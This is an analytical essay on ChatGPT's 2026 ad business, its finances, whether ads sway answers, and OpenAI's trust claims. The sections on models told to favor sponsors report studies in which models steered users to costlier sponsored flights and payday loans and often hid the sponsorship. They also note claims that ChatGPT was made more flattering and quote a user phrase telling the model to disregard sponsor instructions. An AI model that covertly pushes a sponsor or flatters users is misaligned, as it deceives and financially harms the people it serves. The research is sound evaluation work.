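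Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, serving them is expensive, and ads bring in money from them. The argument that ads therefore keep capable AI free or cheap goes further than these facts support. In late 2026, ads probably still brought in less than free users cost, and OpenAI's paying customers covered the difference.

### How many people pay nothing

OpenAI hasn't published a regular breakdown of free and paying users, but its revenue gives a rough idea. The company took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $1.9 billion a month, according to Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter by the technology critic Ed Zitron. The research firm Sacra puts businesses at more than half of OpenAI's revenue. If that was already true in the first quarter, individual subscribers paid less than $950 million a month.

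At $20 each, the US price of Plus, that is about 48 million subscribers. If they all paid Go's $8 instead, it would be 119 million. ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users early in the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, so between 87% and 95% of them paid nothing. The higher figure is more likely, because some subscribers pay far more than $20. By November the business was larger. The same calculation at $20 gives about 100 million subscribers, which leaves roughly 900 million people using ChatGPT for free.

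### What free users cost

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13.07 billion, according to audited accounts described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The spending included $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for the direct cost of providing its products. Neither figure is broken down between free and paying users.

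Two other figures allow an estimate. Sacra puts the cost of inference, which means running finished models to answer people, at $8.4 billion in 2025. OpenAI also tracks a "compute margin," the share of revenue left after it has paid to run models for paying users. It rose from about 52% at the end of 2024 to about 70% in October 2025, according to Muppidi, in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*. Whatever inference paying users don't account for should belong mostly to free users:

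cost of free users = total inference cost − revenue × (1 − compute margin)

At a 70% margin, free users cost $4.5 billion ($8.4 billion − $3.9 billion). At a 52% margin, they cost $2.1 billion. The true margin was between the two for most of the year, so free users accounted for roughly 25% to 54% of the inference bill.

Sacra projects that inference will cost $14.1 billion in 2026. If free users' share has stayed the same, they will cost $3.5 billion to $7.5 billion this year, or about $4 to $8 each. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from sources that may define costs differently. Business use has also been growing quickly, which would reduce free users' share.

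Free users are also getting cheaper to serve. In June, OpenAI engineers told colleagues that they had more than halved the cost of inference, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*. After trying the new techniques on people who use ChatGPT without an account, they needed only a few hundred Nvidia chips to serve all of them. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, 500 chips cost about $13 million a year, which ad revenue at its March rate would have covered several times over. These visitors get very few features, though, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* cautioned that the savings might not carry over to the full product.

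A month later, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, TechSpot reported. At the new price, an answer that takes 1,000 tokens read and 500 written costs $0.0008. Showing one ad at a CPM of $25 brings in 2.5 cents, enough for 31 such answers, compared with six at the old price.

By that measure, ads may already cover the cost of serving someone who asks a few dozen short questions a week, and the estimate of $4 to $8 a year may be too high. But free users also upload files and make images, their long conversations require the model to process far more text, and OpenAI may be answering them with a more expensive model than Luna.

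### How much of the bill ads cover

The table compares annualized ad revenue at three points in 2026 with OpenAI's revenue and costs.

| Ad revenue as a share of | March ($100 million) | November ($2 billion) | Cyber Monday ($3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | 0.4% | 4% | 6% |
| Estimated cost of serving free users in 2026 | 1% to 3% | 27% to 57% | 40% to 86% |
| Operating loss, at an annual rate | 0.4% | 4% | 6% |
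| Forecast spending on training in 2026 | 0.3% | 6% | 9% |

The last column is based on Cyber Monday alone, so 4% is the better estimate of ads' share of revenue. For all of 2026, the share will be about 2%, since OpenAI will earn roughly $0.75 billion from ads and expects about $35 billion in total revenue.

In March, ads covered almost none of the cost of free access. By November, after nine months of advertising, they may have been covering a quarter to a half of it. But some of the ad revenue goes to running the ad business itself, including sales staff, commissions, and additional language models that match ads to conversations.

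The rest comes mainly from subscribers and businesses. If the compute margin is still 70%, OpenAI has about $24.5 billion left in 2026 after running models for its paying customers, several times what free users cost. The research group Epoch AI also estimated a surplus, though a smaller one, for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It estimated that the model brought in $6 billion in revenue and cost $4 billion to run.

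The share of costs that ads cover also varies widely by country. If $1.4 billion of the $2 billion in November came from the United States, the roughly 80 million eligible users there brought in about $17 each, probably more than they cost to serve. Users elsewhere brought in less than $1 each. Ads may therefore already pay for free access in the United States but fall far short in countries where fewer people can afford a subscription, even though the access argument is supposed to be about people who can't afford one.

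### Serving users and training models

OpenAI would still lose money even if ads covered the whole cost of serving free users, because it spends much more on training new models. Early in 2026 it planned to spend $32 billion on training that year and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder. Ad revenue would have to be 16 times its November level to cover training in 2026.

OpenAI forecast a total of $191.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 to 2030 and nearly $440 billion in training costs through 2030. Ads would therefore pay for less than half the cost of training even if every forecast came true. OpenAI is already far behind its ad revenue forecast for 2026.

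Whether training belongs in the cost of free access is debatable. OpenAI would have to train new models for its business customers even if it closed the free plan, and another million free users wouldn't make training more expensive. But OpenAI promises free users capable AI, and a free ChatGPT that never got a new model would soon compare poorly with its rivals. The cost without training is the right one for judging whether free users are a burden, but the total including training matters for whether OpenAI can keep operating this way.

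OpenAI can't currently pay for free access to ChatGPT without investors. Where's Your Ed At calculates that the company lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter, or about $6.95 billion, excluding stock-based pay. Including stock-based pay, its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion next year (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). A year of ad revenue would cover about six days of that cash burn.

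### Would free access shrink without ads?

OpenAI offered ChatGPT for free for more than three years before it showed an ad. Some free users later subscribe or persuade their employers to pay, so OpenAI would probably have kept some kind of free plan even without ads. Ads are more likely to affect how generous that plan is than whether it exists.

One piece of direct evidence that ads pay for free access is that free users who switch ads off get fewer messages, so OpenAI does give access in exchange for seeing ads. But a company can create that difference by lowering the limit for people who refuse ads, without raising it for people who accept them. OpenAI could support its January promise of "fewer usage limits" by publishing the free plan's limits before and after ads arrived in each country, though cheaper inference could explain some of any improvement.

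OpenAI hasn't committed to spending ad revenue on free access either. The money goes into the same accounts as its other revenue. Bloomberg described the move into ads as part of an effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock market listing. Go subscribers pay and still see ads, which fits the promise of cheap access but not free access. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI also left open the possibility of ads on other paid plans. Ads on a $20-a-month plan would be hard to defend as a way to help people who can't pay.

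### Subscriptions, business sales and commissions

OpenAI could raise the same money in other ways, most of which it already uses. At the US price of $96 a year, about 21 million new Go subscribers, or only around 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, would match the $2 billion from ads. But Where's Your Ed At reports that OpenAI has had trouble turning free users into paying ones. Go subscribers also cost more to serve than free users because they can send ten times as many messages.

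In early 2025, Altman preferred charging commissions on purchases. At the 2% rate he suggested, producing $2 billion a year would require people to buy $100 billion of goods through ChatGPT, more than six times what Americans spent online on Cyber Monday. One advantage of commissions is that a shop pays only when it sells something. But a commission brings in nothing when someone reads ChatGPT's advice and then buys in a store, while an ad shown to that person still earns money if the advertiser pays by the impression.

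Selling to businesses has worked much better. It brings in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and Anthropic relies on it for nearly all of its business.

### Anthropic's pledge and Altman's reply

In *Claude is a space to think*, published on 4 February 2026, Anthropic promised that there would be no sponsored links beside conversations with Claude and no product placements or advertiser influence in its answers. Anthropic objected mainly to the incentives that ads create. It conceded that advertising lets companies offer services such as email for free, and said that other AI companies might reasonably choose differently. It planned to widen access to Claude by improving the smaller models behind its free version, giving nonprofits discounts, and perhaps adding cheaper subscriptions and regional prices.

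Anthropic's commercials criticized ads in AI, with titles such as "Betrayal" and "Deception" and the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude," according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, already carried ads at the time.

Altman replied on X that the commercials were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI had promised not to put ads into answers the way the commercials showed. He wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people," while OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions. He added that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than Americans used Claude at all.

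Altman's remark about rich people was unfair to Anthropic, which has a free version. His point about scale was stronger, because a company with few free users can easily pay for them out of its other sales. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Serving 900 million free users at $4 to $8 a year each would cost it roughly $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a quarter, or 8% to 16% of its revenue. Anthropic could cover that, but it would use up nearly all or all of its operating profit.

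Advertising supports free access to Google's Gemini app too, but the ads are in Google's search results instead of the chatbot.

In August, OpenAI was still arguing that ads pay for free access to ChatGPT. Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing included no ad business, and on 24 November Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that Anthropic was still ruling out ads in Claude.

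Anthropic's pledge isn't permanent. The company said it would be "transparent about our reasons" if it needed to revisit its approach. One reader commenting on MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) took this to mean that ads were coming eventually. Anthropic now has public shareholders and owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. It also returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, of $567 million, so the pledge will be harder to keep if business sales slow.

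## Whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers

Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude because of the incentives they create. OpenAI's defense is answer independence, which it states in one sentence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The sentence could mean any of three things:

1. Separation: ChatGPT writes its reply without the ad or the advertiser's bid in its input.
2. Training: OpenAI doesn't train or instruct the model in ways that favor advertisers.
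3. Product decisions: ad income doesn't affect how OpenAI designs ChatGPT, including which models it releases.

The outside evidence is fairly consistent with ads being kept separate from ChatGPT's answers. Only OpenAI's own statements support the claim that advertising doesn't influence training, and there are some early reasons to doubt that product decisions are independent of advertising.

### Does the model have the ad in front of it?

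EconoTimes reported in October that OpenAI runs its ad services, models and code separately from the system that writes replies. This is the company's own description, but it is consistent with what outsiders can observe.

*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), the original account of the SE Ranking test, reports that 12,974 of the firm's 50,006 prompts, all run on 23 July, returned an ad. The answer named the advertiser in 4.44% of those cases and cited its website in 3.63%. It cited the exact page advertised only 12 times.

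Even if ads had caused every one of those mentions, they would have put the advertiser's name into only about 576 of the 12,974 answers, or 4.4%. The true number is surely much lower, because Booking.com bought 63% of the travel ads and an answer about hotels may well mention Booking.com anyway. About one ad in seven had nothing to do with the prompt, but leaving those out raises the maximum only to 5.2%.

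Counting names doesn't capture other kinds of influence, though. ChatGPT could leave out a competitor, skip a warning, or describe a type of product too favorably without naming the advertiser.

A smaller test by the advertising firm Floodlight had a similar result. In 550 queries across 11 product categories, ChatGPT almost never recommended the brand that was advertising, according to the Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising*. Only 16% of the queries returned an ad, so the finding is based on about 88 cases. Floodlight sells ad services and SE Ranking sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, so both benefit if companies believe that an ad won't buy them a recommendation.

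The academics Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They found the ads "clearly separated from the LLM's response text." This separation doesn't show that the text above an ad would have been the same without it.

Finding out whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers would require comparing its answers with and without ads, and no outside group appears to have published such a test. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by setting up two groups of Free accounts, switching ads off in one, and sending both the same prompts. Both groups should be on the Free plan because a paid plan may use a different model. Whenever an ad appeared, the researchers would check both groups' answers for the advertiser's name. Detecting a rise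 from 4% to 5% in the share of answers naming the advertiser would take roughly 6,700 prompts that return an ad, and SE Ranking collected nearly twice that many in a day.

Users can also choose to show an ad to the model through the ad's "Ask ChatGPT" option. The model can then read the ad and comment on the product, using information it has about the user, MediaPost reported. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, said this would "reinforce neutrality." It will if ChatGPT tells users when an advertised product doesn't suit them, such as a mattress that is too soft for someone with a bad back. Researchers could check by asking about the same mattress through the ad and in a fresh chat.

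Ads can also reach a model through outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tool servers that put ads into the results they return, which an AI system then reads. Ads could reach ChatGPT this way even if OpenAI keeps its own ads out of the model's input.

### Training and instructions

Reports emerged in December 2025 that OpenAI's models might prioritize sponsored content in their replies, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Simo denied this on X when OpenAI announced the ad test in January. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user.

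Outsiders can't confirm whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites the writer Alberto Romano, who pointed out that users can't tell whether OpenAI has tweaked responses to favor a product without access to its training data and fine-tuning.

Training could let ads influence ChatGPT's answers even if the ad system is separate, because training happens before the user types anything. Companies train chatbots partly by scoring their replies and reinforcing the ones that score well. If ad clicks counted toward the score, the model would gradually learn to write replies that make people want to click on ads, even if OpenAI never taught it any advertiser's name. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI uses ad clicks this way.

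The with-and-without test would also miss any bias introduced in training, because both groups of accounts would be using the same model and the bias would affect their answers equally.

### Models told to favor a sponsor

Researchers have tested what models do when an operator asks them to promote a sponsor. These experiments put the sponsor's name or ad into the model's instructions, or write the ad into the reply. OpenAI says it does neither in ChatGPT, so the results suggest what might happen if it started to, but don't measure the effect of ChatGPT's current ads.

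Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, encouraged but didn't require the model to favor certain airlines. The user then asked for a recommendation. Of the two flights available, one was from a sponsor and the other was about half the price.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. These were the average rates for some of the leading ones:

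| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

The models did this more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Neither group had asked to pay more for a comparable flight, though the extra $700 might bother a richer person less.

Wu and colleagues also used a system prompt to instruct the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many models improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly got worse, and often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time. Operators therefore can't rely on such an instruction to protect users from a sponsor's influence.

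In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline and wanted to book. GPT-5.1 still brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials. When models did this, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so checking these conversations for factual errors would not have revealed the commercial bias.

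### Asking for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models, with 100 trials for each model and condition. Ten were open models, which anyone can download, and two were older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700.

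Maier and colleagues then tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a short request to their message. The table gives the share of trials in which the model still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
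| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table worked best, but the paper's title overstates the table's effect. The same request told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction without a table had already cut the rate to 2.4% in the open models. Nobody tested a table alone. Someone choosing a hotel or a doctor can't just ask for the cheapest, so they might get much less protection.

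The starting rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on which AI model judged the replies. Each judge read a reply and decided which flight it recommended. For the same replies from the ten open models, the rate was 47% with one judge, 65% with another and 71% with a third. With the table request, it was below 2% with all three, so the improvement is real whichever judge is right.

The match with the original study is also looser than Maier and colleagues suggest. They compare a baseline figure of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 with 0.86 in the earlier paper. Their figure is on a logarithmic scale, where 0.81 means a probability of about 69%. The earlier figures all lie between 0 and 1 and look more like plain probabilities, so 0.86 would mean 86%. Still, all ten open models recommended the sponsor more often to richer users, as most of the original 23 had.

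Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo how much commission a booking site would earn. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. If newer models also respond this little to the size of the payment, OpenAI's separation of answers from bids would do little to keep ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers unless OpenAI also hid the advertiser's identity from the model.

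The most worrying result came when a user described money trouble to an assistant instructed to promote three payday lenders, which make small, very expensive short-term loans. The open models brought up payday loans in 95.8% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

Maier and colleagues counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan," so a warning against payday loans would count too. They read 30 replies and concluded that such errors affected fewer than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, because even a true error rate of nearly 10% could produce a sample with no errors. But even with a 10% error rate, the models would have promoted the loans in the great majority of trials. Wu and colleagues got 71% for the newer GPT-5.1.

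OpenAI's rule against ads near sensitive topics might keep such a lender's ads away from such a user, but the models themselves provided almost no protection in these experiments.

### Two ways of writing an ad into an answer

*GEM-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of putting an ad inside a reply. One puts the ad in the system prompt and lets the model work it into the answer. The other has the model write an ad-free answer, inserts a sentence about the product where it interrupts least, and then smooths the transition.

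An AI judge scored the replies for accuracy and for how trustworthy they seemed, with 90 as the highest possible score:

| | Ad in the system prompt | Ad added afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot questions: accuracy | 62 | 80 |
| Chatbot questions: trust | 55 | 70 |
| Product searches: accuracy | 43 | 60 |
| Product searches: trust | 23 | 37 |

One question was how to get from Zürich's main station to a shopping mall. The model with the ad in its system prompt suggested Megabus, a long-distance coach company that doesn't operate in Zürich. The version with the ad added afterward told the user which tram to take and then recommended a transit app.

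Putting the ad in the system prompt gave an estimated click-through rate of 42% in the product searches, compared with 39% for the best alternative. Real ads in ChatGPT get about 1%, so these estimates are useful only for comparing the methods. The system prompt method also needed about half as many output tokens in the chatbot tests. A company that judged the two methods by clicks and cost could easily choose the one that gives worse answers.

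The comparison ranks two ways of inserting ads but leaves out answers without ads, so it doesn't show how much harm either method does. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), which introduced the system-prompt method, compared it with a model that had no ads and found that scores on some benchmarks fell by only about 2%. The two findings are compatible, because a model can keep nearly all of its general knowledge and still give a wrong answer to a practical question, such as which bus to take.

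Adding the ad after the model drafts its answer would still let the ad influence what the user reads, because the final step rewrites the draft to fit the ad. The model writes the draft without any ad, which would satisfy a narrow reading of answer independence, but the user never sees that draft.

### Product decisions

Ad income could change ChatGPT's answers even if OpenAI never wrote an ad into one. Suppose OpenAI is testing two equally accurate versions of its model, and version B more often ends a reply by offering to compare products. Out of 1,000 conversations, 200 turn to shopping with version A and 260 with version B. If a quarter of those shopping conversations get an ad, version A produces 50 ads and version B produces 65.

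Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT, and the second earns 30% more from ads, although it had no ads in its input and nobody trained it to favor an advertiser. If OpenAI releases that version because of the extra income, ads have influenced what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent wouldn't prevent this, because a version can earn more without making conversations longer.

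The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that ChatGPT mentioned brands less often in the weeks before OpenAI announced ads, and interpreted this as a way to create scarcity so that companies would have to pay (Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads*).

The timing doesn't fit that theory well. Forty-six days before the announcement was 1 December 2025, the day before Altman stopped the advertising work. OpenAI was hurrying to improve ChatGPT that month, so ordinary product changes are a likelier cause. Seer also reported that brand visibility jumped from about 37% to 46% on announcement day and then immediately fell back. Seer suggested that OpenAI might have been showing off, but a measure that can move that much in a day is too noisy to be evidence of a company's motives.

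OpenAI's own plans are a better reason for concern. In August, OpenAI said it would explore ways for businesses to interact with people "in more native ways in ChatGPT." A native ad takes the form of the material around it, which in ChatGPT is mostly answers. OpenAI repeated in the same post that ads are always separate from answers, so it may have had something like Sponsored Agents in mind. But native ads will be harder to keep clearly separate.

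For now, OpenAI's approach to ads is similar to its competitors'. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviewed the main AI assistants in May and found that those selling ads generally kept them visibly separate from the reply. It found no company that openly auctions space inside generated text, although academics have published several designs for such auctions.

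### The incentive argument

The case for expecting trouble has four premises:

1. OpenAI's ad revenue depends on people's attention and on conversations about things they might buy.
2. Companies optimize what pays them.
3. ChatGPT's answers affect how many ads people see and click.
4. Ads will bring in a growing share of OpenAI's income.

If all four are true, commercial pressure on the answers will grow.

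The dependence on attention is hardly in dispute, since advertisers pay OpenAI for views or for clicks.

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote about the influence of ads on search results well before they sold any. In a 1998 paper on their new search engine, they said that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers." Their example was a search for "cellular phone." Google's top result was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also observed that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want.

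That applies at least as well to ChatGPT. If it names the best meal kit for a family of four and explains why, the user has much less reason to click a rival's ad below the answer than if the answer had been vaguer.

Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the ads, had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. Her argument was mostly about what companies optimize for, and she doesn't object to advertising itself. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones wouldn't, because the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules."

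She cited Facebook as a precedent because it promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then weakened those promises. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she also argued that OpenAI was already optimizing for engagement and making ChatGPT more flattering despite internal warnings. If she is right, commercial pressure was affecting ChatGPT's answers before OpenAI sold any ads.

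dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post for the Canadian policy clinic CIPPIC, goes further and describes the advertiser as a second customer, "the one with the real money." For OpenAI this is wrong at present, because businesses and subscribers still bring in nearly all of its revenue. The premise that ads will matter more depends on growth that has been fast but well short of OpenAI's forecasts.

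The argument shows that OpenAI will face pressure, but not that it will give in. Google's history supports both sides. Google became the world's largest seller of ads, and it has always maintained that advertisers can't buy a better place in its unpaid results. But its ads have taken up more of the page and become harder to tell from those results. If ChatGPT follows the same course, its ads will become more prominent and more like its answers long before advertisers can pay to put a sentence in an answer.

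NYU Stern's center doubts that advertisers will be content with a labeled box when ChatGPT's strength is its personal conversations. So far, they have been satisfied enough to keep increasing their spending on it. If returns are disappointing, they could ask for a stronger form of advertising.

### Is trust worth more than ad income?

OpenAI replies that letting advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers would ruin both the chatbot and its ad business. People use ChatGPT because they believe its answers, the argument goes, and advertisers want to reach those users. In January, OpenAI said it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

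On current figures, OpenAI has a strong financial reason not to tilt answers toward advertisers. If doing so raised November's $2 billion in annualized ad revenue by 10%, OpenAI would gain $200 million a year. Losing just over 0.4% of its other revenue, which runs at about $48 billion a year, would cancel that gain.

OpenAI's reply gets weaker as ads make up more of its revenue, and the company plans to earn $100 billion a year from them. If ads made up half of its revenue, the same 10% increase in ad revenue would equal 10% of its revenue from everything else. A very large number of customers would have to leave to cancel out that gain.

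The threat of losing users also deters bias only if people would notice it. A sponsored paragraph in the middle of an answer would cause an uproar, but users wouldn't notice if the model became slightly less likely to mention that most people don't need an extended warranty. Brin and Page made this point too, when they warned that a search engine could quietly add a small bonus for friendly companies.

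### What would make the principle checkable

OpenAI ended its launch post by listing what "will always remain true," beginning with independent and unbiased answers. This clear public promise may have some legal force in the United States. Wu and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission can treat a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment. But the commission would first have to find out about the payment.

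Qiu and Mei give a useful definition of what an auditor should measure:

commercial influence = chance of a recommendation with the intervention − chance without it

OpenAI could continuously measure whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers by turning off the ad system for a random group of users and comparing their answers with those other users get. If ChatGPT recommended a meal kit company in 6% of relevant answers with the ad system on and 4% with it off, the influence would be 2 percentage points. OpenAI could publish the result every quarter without revealing anyone's conversations.

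Testing whether ads influence training requires a different method, because everyone uses the same trained model. Researchers could record how often ChatGPT recommends a few hundred companies before and after they start advertising, and compare them with similar companies that never advertise. If the rate rose from 4% to 6% for advertisers and from 4% to 5% for the others, the extra percentage point might come from other marketing the advertisers did at the same time. But if the gap appeared repeatedly when OpenAI released new models, the company would have a hard time dismissing it. Outside researchers could start this test now without OpenAI's permission.

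OpenAI could make their work easier by publishing the system prompts it uses on Free and Go, with a dated record of every change. The flight experiments show how much a sentence or two in a system prompt can change a model's answers.

Finding out why OpenAI chose one version of ChatGPT over another requires access to the company's records, because tests of the answers can't show it. OpenAI could commit to keeping ad clicks and ad revenue out of the scores it uses to train its models and out of decisions about which to release. It could also let an outside auditor check its training data and release documents against that rule. Hitzig asked for oversight with real power, "not a blog post of principles." At a minimum, the auditor would need the right to publish findings that OpenAI dislikes. The rule should also cover commissions on purchases, the business model Altman once preferred, because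 a shop that pays OpenAI for each sale could influence an answer without buying an ad.

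## Whether ads reduce users' trust

In the March statement that Babu reported, OpenAI said it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few users dismissed the ads, but it didn't define the metrics or publish a number for either claim. Nobody outside the company can check the claim about trust, though it may well be true, since ads were so rare in March that they could hardly have changed many people's opinion of ChatGPT within six weeks.

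By 31 August, OpenAI had changed its wording to say that its measures of "trust, relevance, and overall experience have remained strong," again without giving data. This is a weaker claim than "no impact," because a score can fall and still be strong.

### What OpenAI might have measured

A company could reasonably use any of these as a trust metric:

- survey scores, such as the average answer to "How much do you trust ChatGPT?"
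- retention, the share of users who come back after a week or a month
- usage, such as messages sent per person
- complaints, including bad ratings for answers

Survey scores for trust and message counts can move in different directions. A user who has begun to doubt ChatGPT may give it a lower score but send more messages, asking it to double-check everything.

For comparison, the polling company Morning Consult publishes the wording of its trust question, so readers know what a change in the score would mean. For *The AI Trust Report* (2026), it asked people whether they trust a brand to do the right thing "a lot," "some," "not much" or "not at all," or have no opinion. One weakness of this question is that someone can distrust OpenAI as a company and still rely on ChatGPT for recipes.

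Whom OpenAI surveys matters as much as what it asks. It was showing ads to fewer than 20% of eligible users a day, so an average across all users could hide an effect on those who saw them. Suppose ChatGPT's trust score is 70 out of 100, and ads lower it to 65 among people who see them. If 20% of the people surveyed have seen ads, the average falls only to 69. With 1,000 people in each survey and a typical standard deviation of 25 points, the average would often change by a point between surveys by chance.

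Over six weeks, more than 20% of eligible users must have seen at least one ad, because different people saw ads on different days. But many of them would have seen only a few, so their reactions are weak evidence of whether ads reduce trust.

To compare fairly the trust of people who see ads with that of people who don't, OpenAI must choose at random who gets ads. Otherwise, other differences between the groups could affect the result. Ads appear mostly when people ask about things to buy, and shoppers may trust ChatGPT more or less than students do. OpenAI may have run a randomized test, since it introduced ads gradually and has the software to do so, but it hasn't said whether it did.

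The March claim was also made when ChatGPT had far fewer ads than it did a few months later. Similarweb found ads in 14% of ChatGPT's responses on US desktop computers in May and 26% in June.

### Why few people dismiss the ads

Each ad has a button to hide it and a separate one to report it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*. The dismissal rate is presumably the share of ads that people hide. Suppose 1,000 people see an ad and 10 of them hide it, a rate of 1%. The other 990 could have reacted in very different ways (the numbers are invented):

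| | Liked the ad | Didn't care | Didn't notice it | Hid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly approval | 700 | 200 | 90 | 10 |
| Mostly indifference | 90 | 700 | 200 | 10 |
| Mostly not noticing | 90 | 200 | 700 | 10 |

OpenAI would report the same low dismissal rate in all three cases. Widespread approval seems the least likely, because fewer than 1% of ad impressions in the United States lead to a click. Nearly all users neither click the ad nor hide it, and the dismissal rate doesn't measure their opinion of it.

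The ad's position also keeps the dismissal rate low, because people can scroll past a box below an answer without closing it, whereas they have to close a pop-up that covers the text they want to read.

In June, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said at the Cannes advertising festival that the number of users closing ads had fallen by 50% since February. EMARKETER's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions* took this as a sign that the ads had become more relevant. The number could also have fallen because the people who dislike ads most had stopped seeing them.

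The share of ads that users dismiss can fall without anyone liking the ads better, if irritated users switch ads off or leave ChatGPT. Suppose 1,000 people see ten ads each, and 100 of them are irritated enough to dismiss two. That makes 200 dismissals out of 10,000 ads, or 2%. If half of the irritated users then switch ads off or leave, the remaining 950 people see 9,500 ads and dismiss 100, or 1.05%. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to publish how many users switched ads off.

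### Three meanings of trust

People who argue about whether ads damage trust often mean different things by the word.

| | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | People say they trust ChatGPT | Surveys |
| Behavior | People keep using ChatGPT and act on its answers | Usage, retention, purchases |
| Warranted trust | People are right to rely on the answers | Tests of the answers themselves |

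People's trust in an adviser doesn't always match the quality of the advice. Ads could lower users' stated trust in ChatGPT without changing the quality of its answers. That would be bad for OpenAI, but users would lose only the benefit of good advice they no longer took.

It would be more dangerous for users if OpenAI let advertisers influence the answers and nobody noticed. People would keep using ChatGPT and saying they trusted it, even though its answers deserved less trust. Satisfaction scores might not reveal the problem either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people each selected a book. Those in the chatbot groups were, if anything, slightly more satisfied than the rest. A trust survey can't substitute for tests of whether ads change ChatGPT's answers.

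### What people say about ads in chatbots

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 48 people about the idea of ads in chatbot answers, conducted in April 2025, ten months before ChatGPT had ads. Of these, 31 (64.6%) called such ads unacceptable and two (4.2%) called them acceptable. Even if the 48 had been a random sample, the true share calling ads unacceptable could have been from about 51% to 78%.

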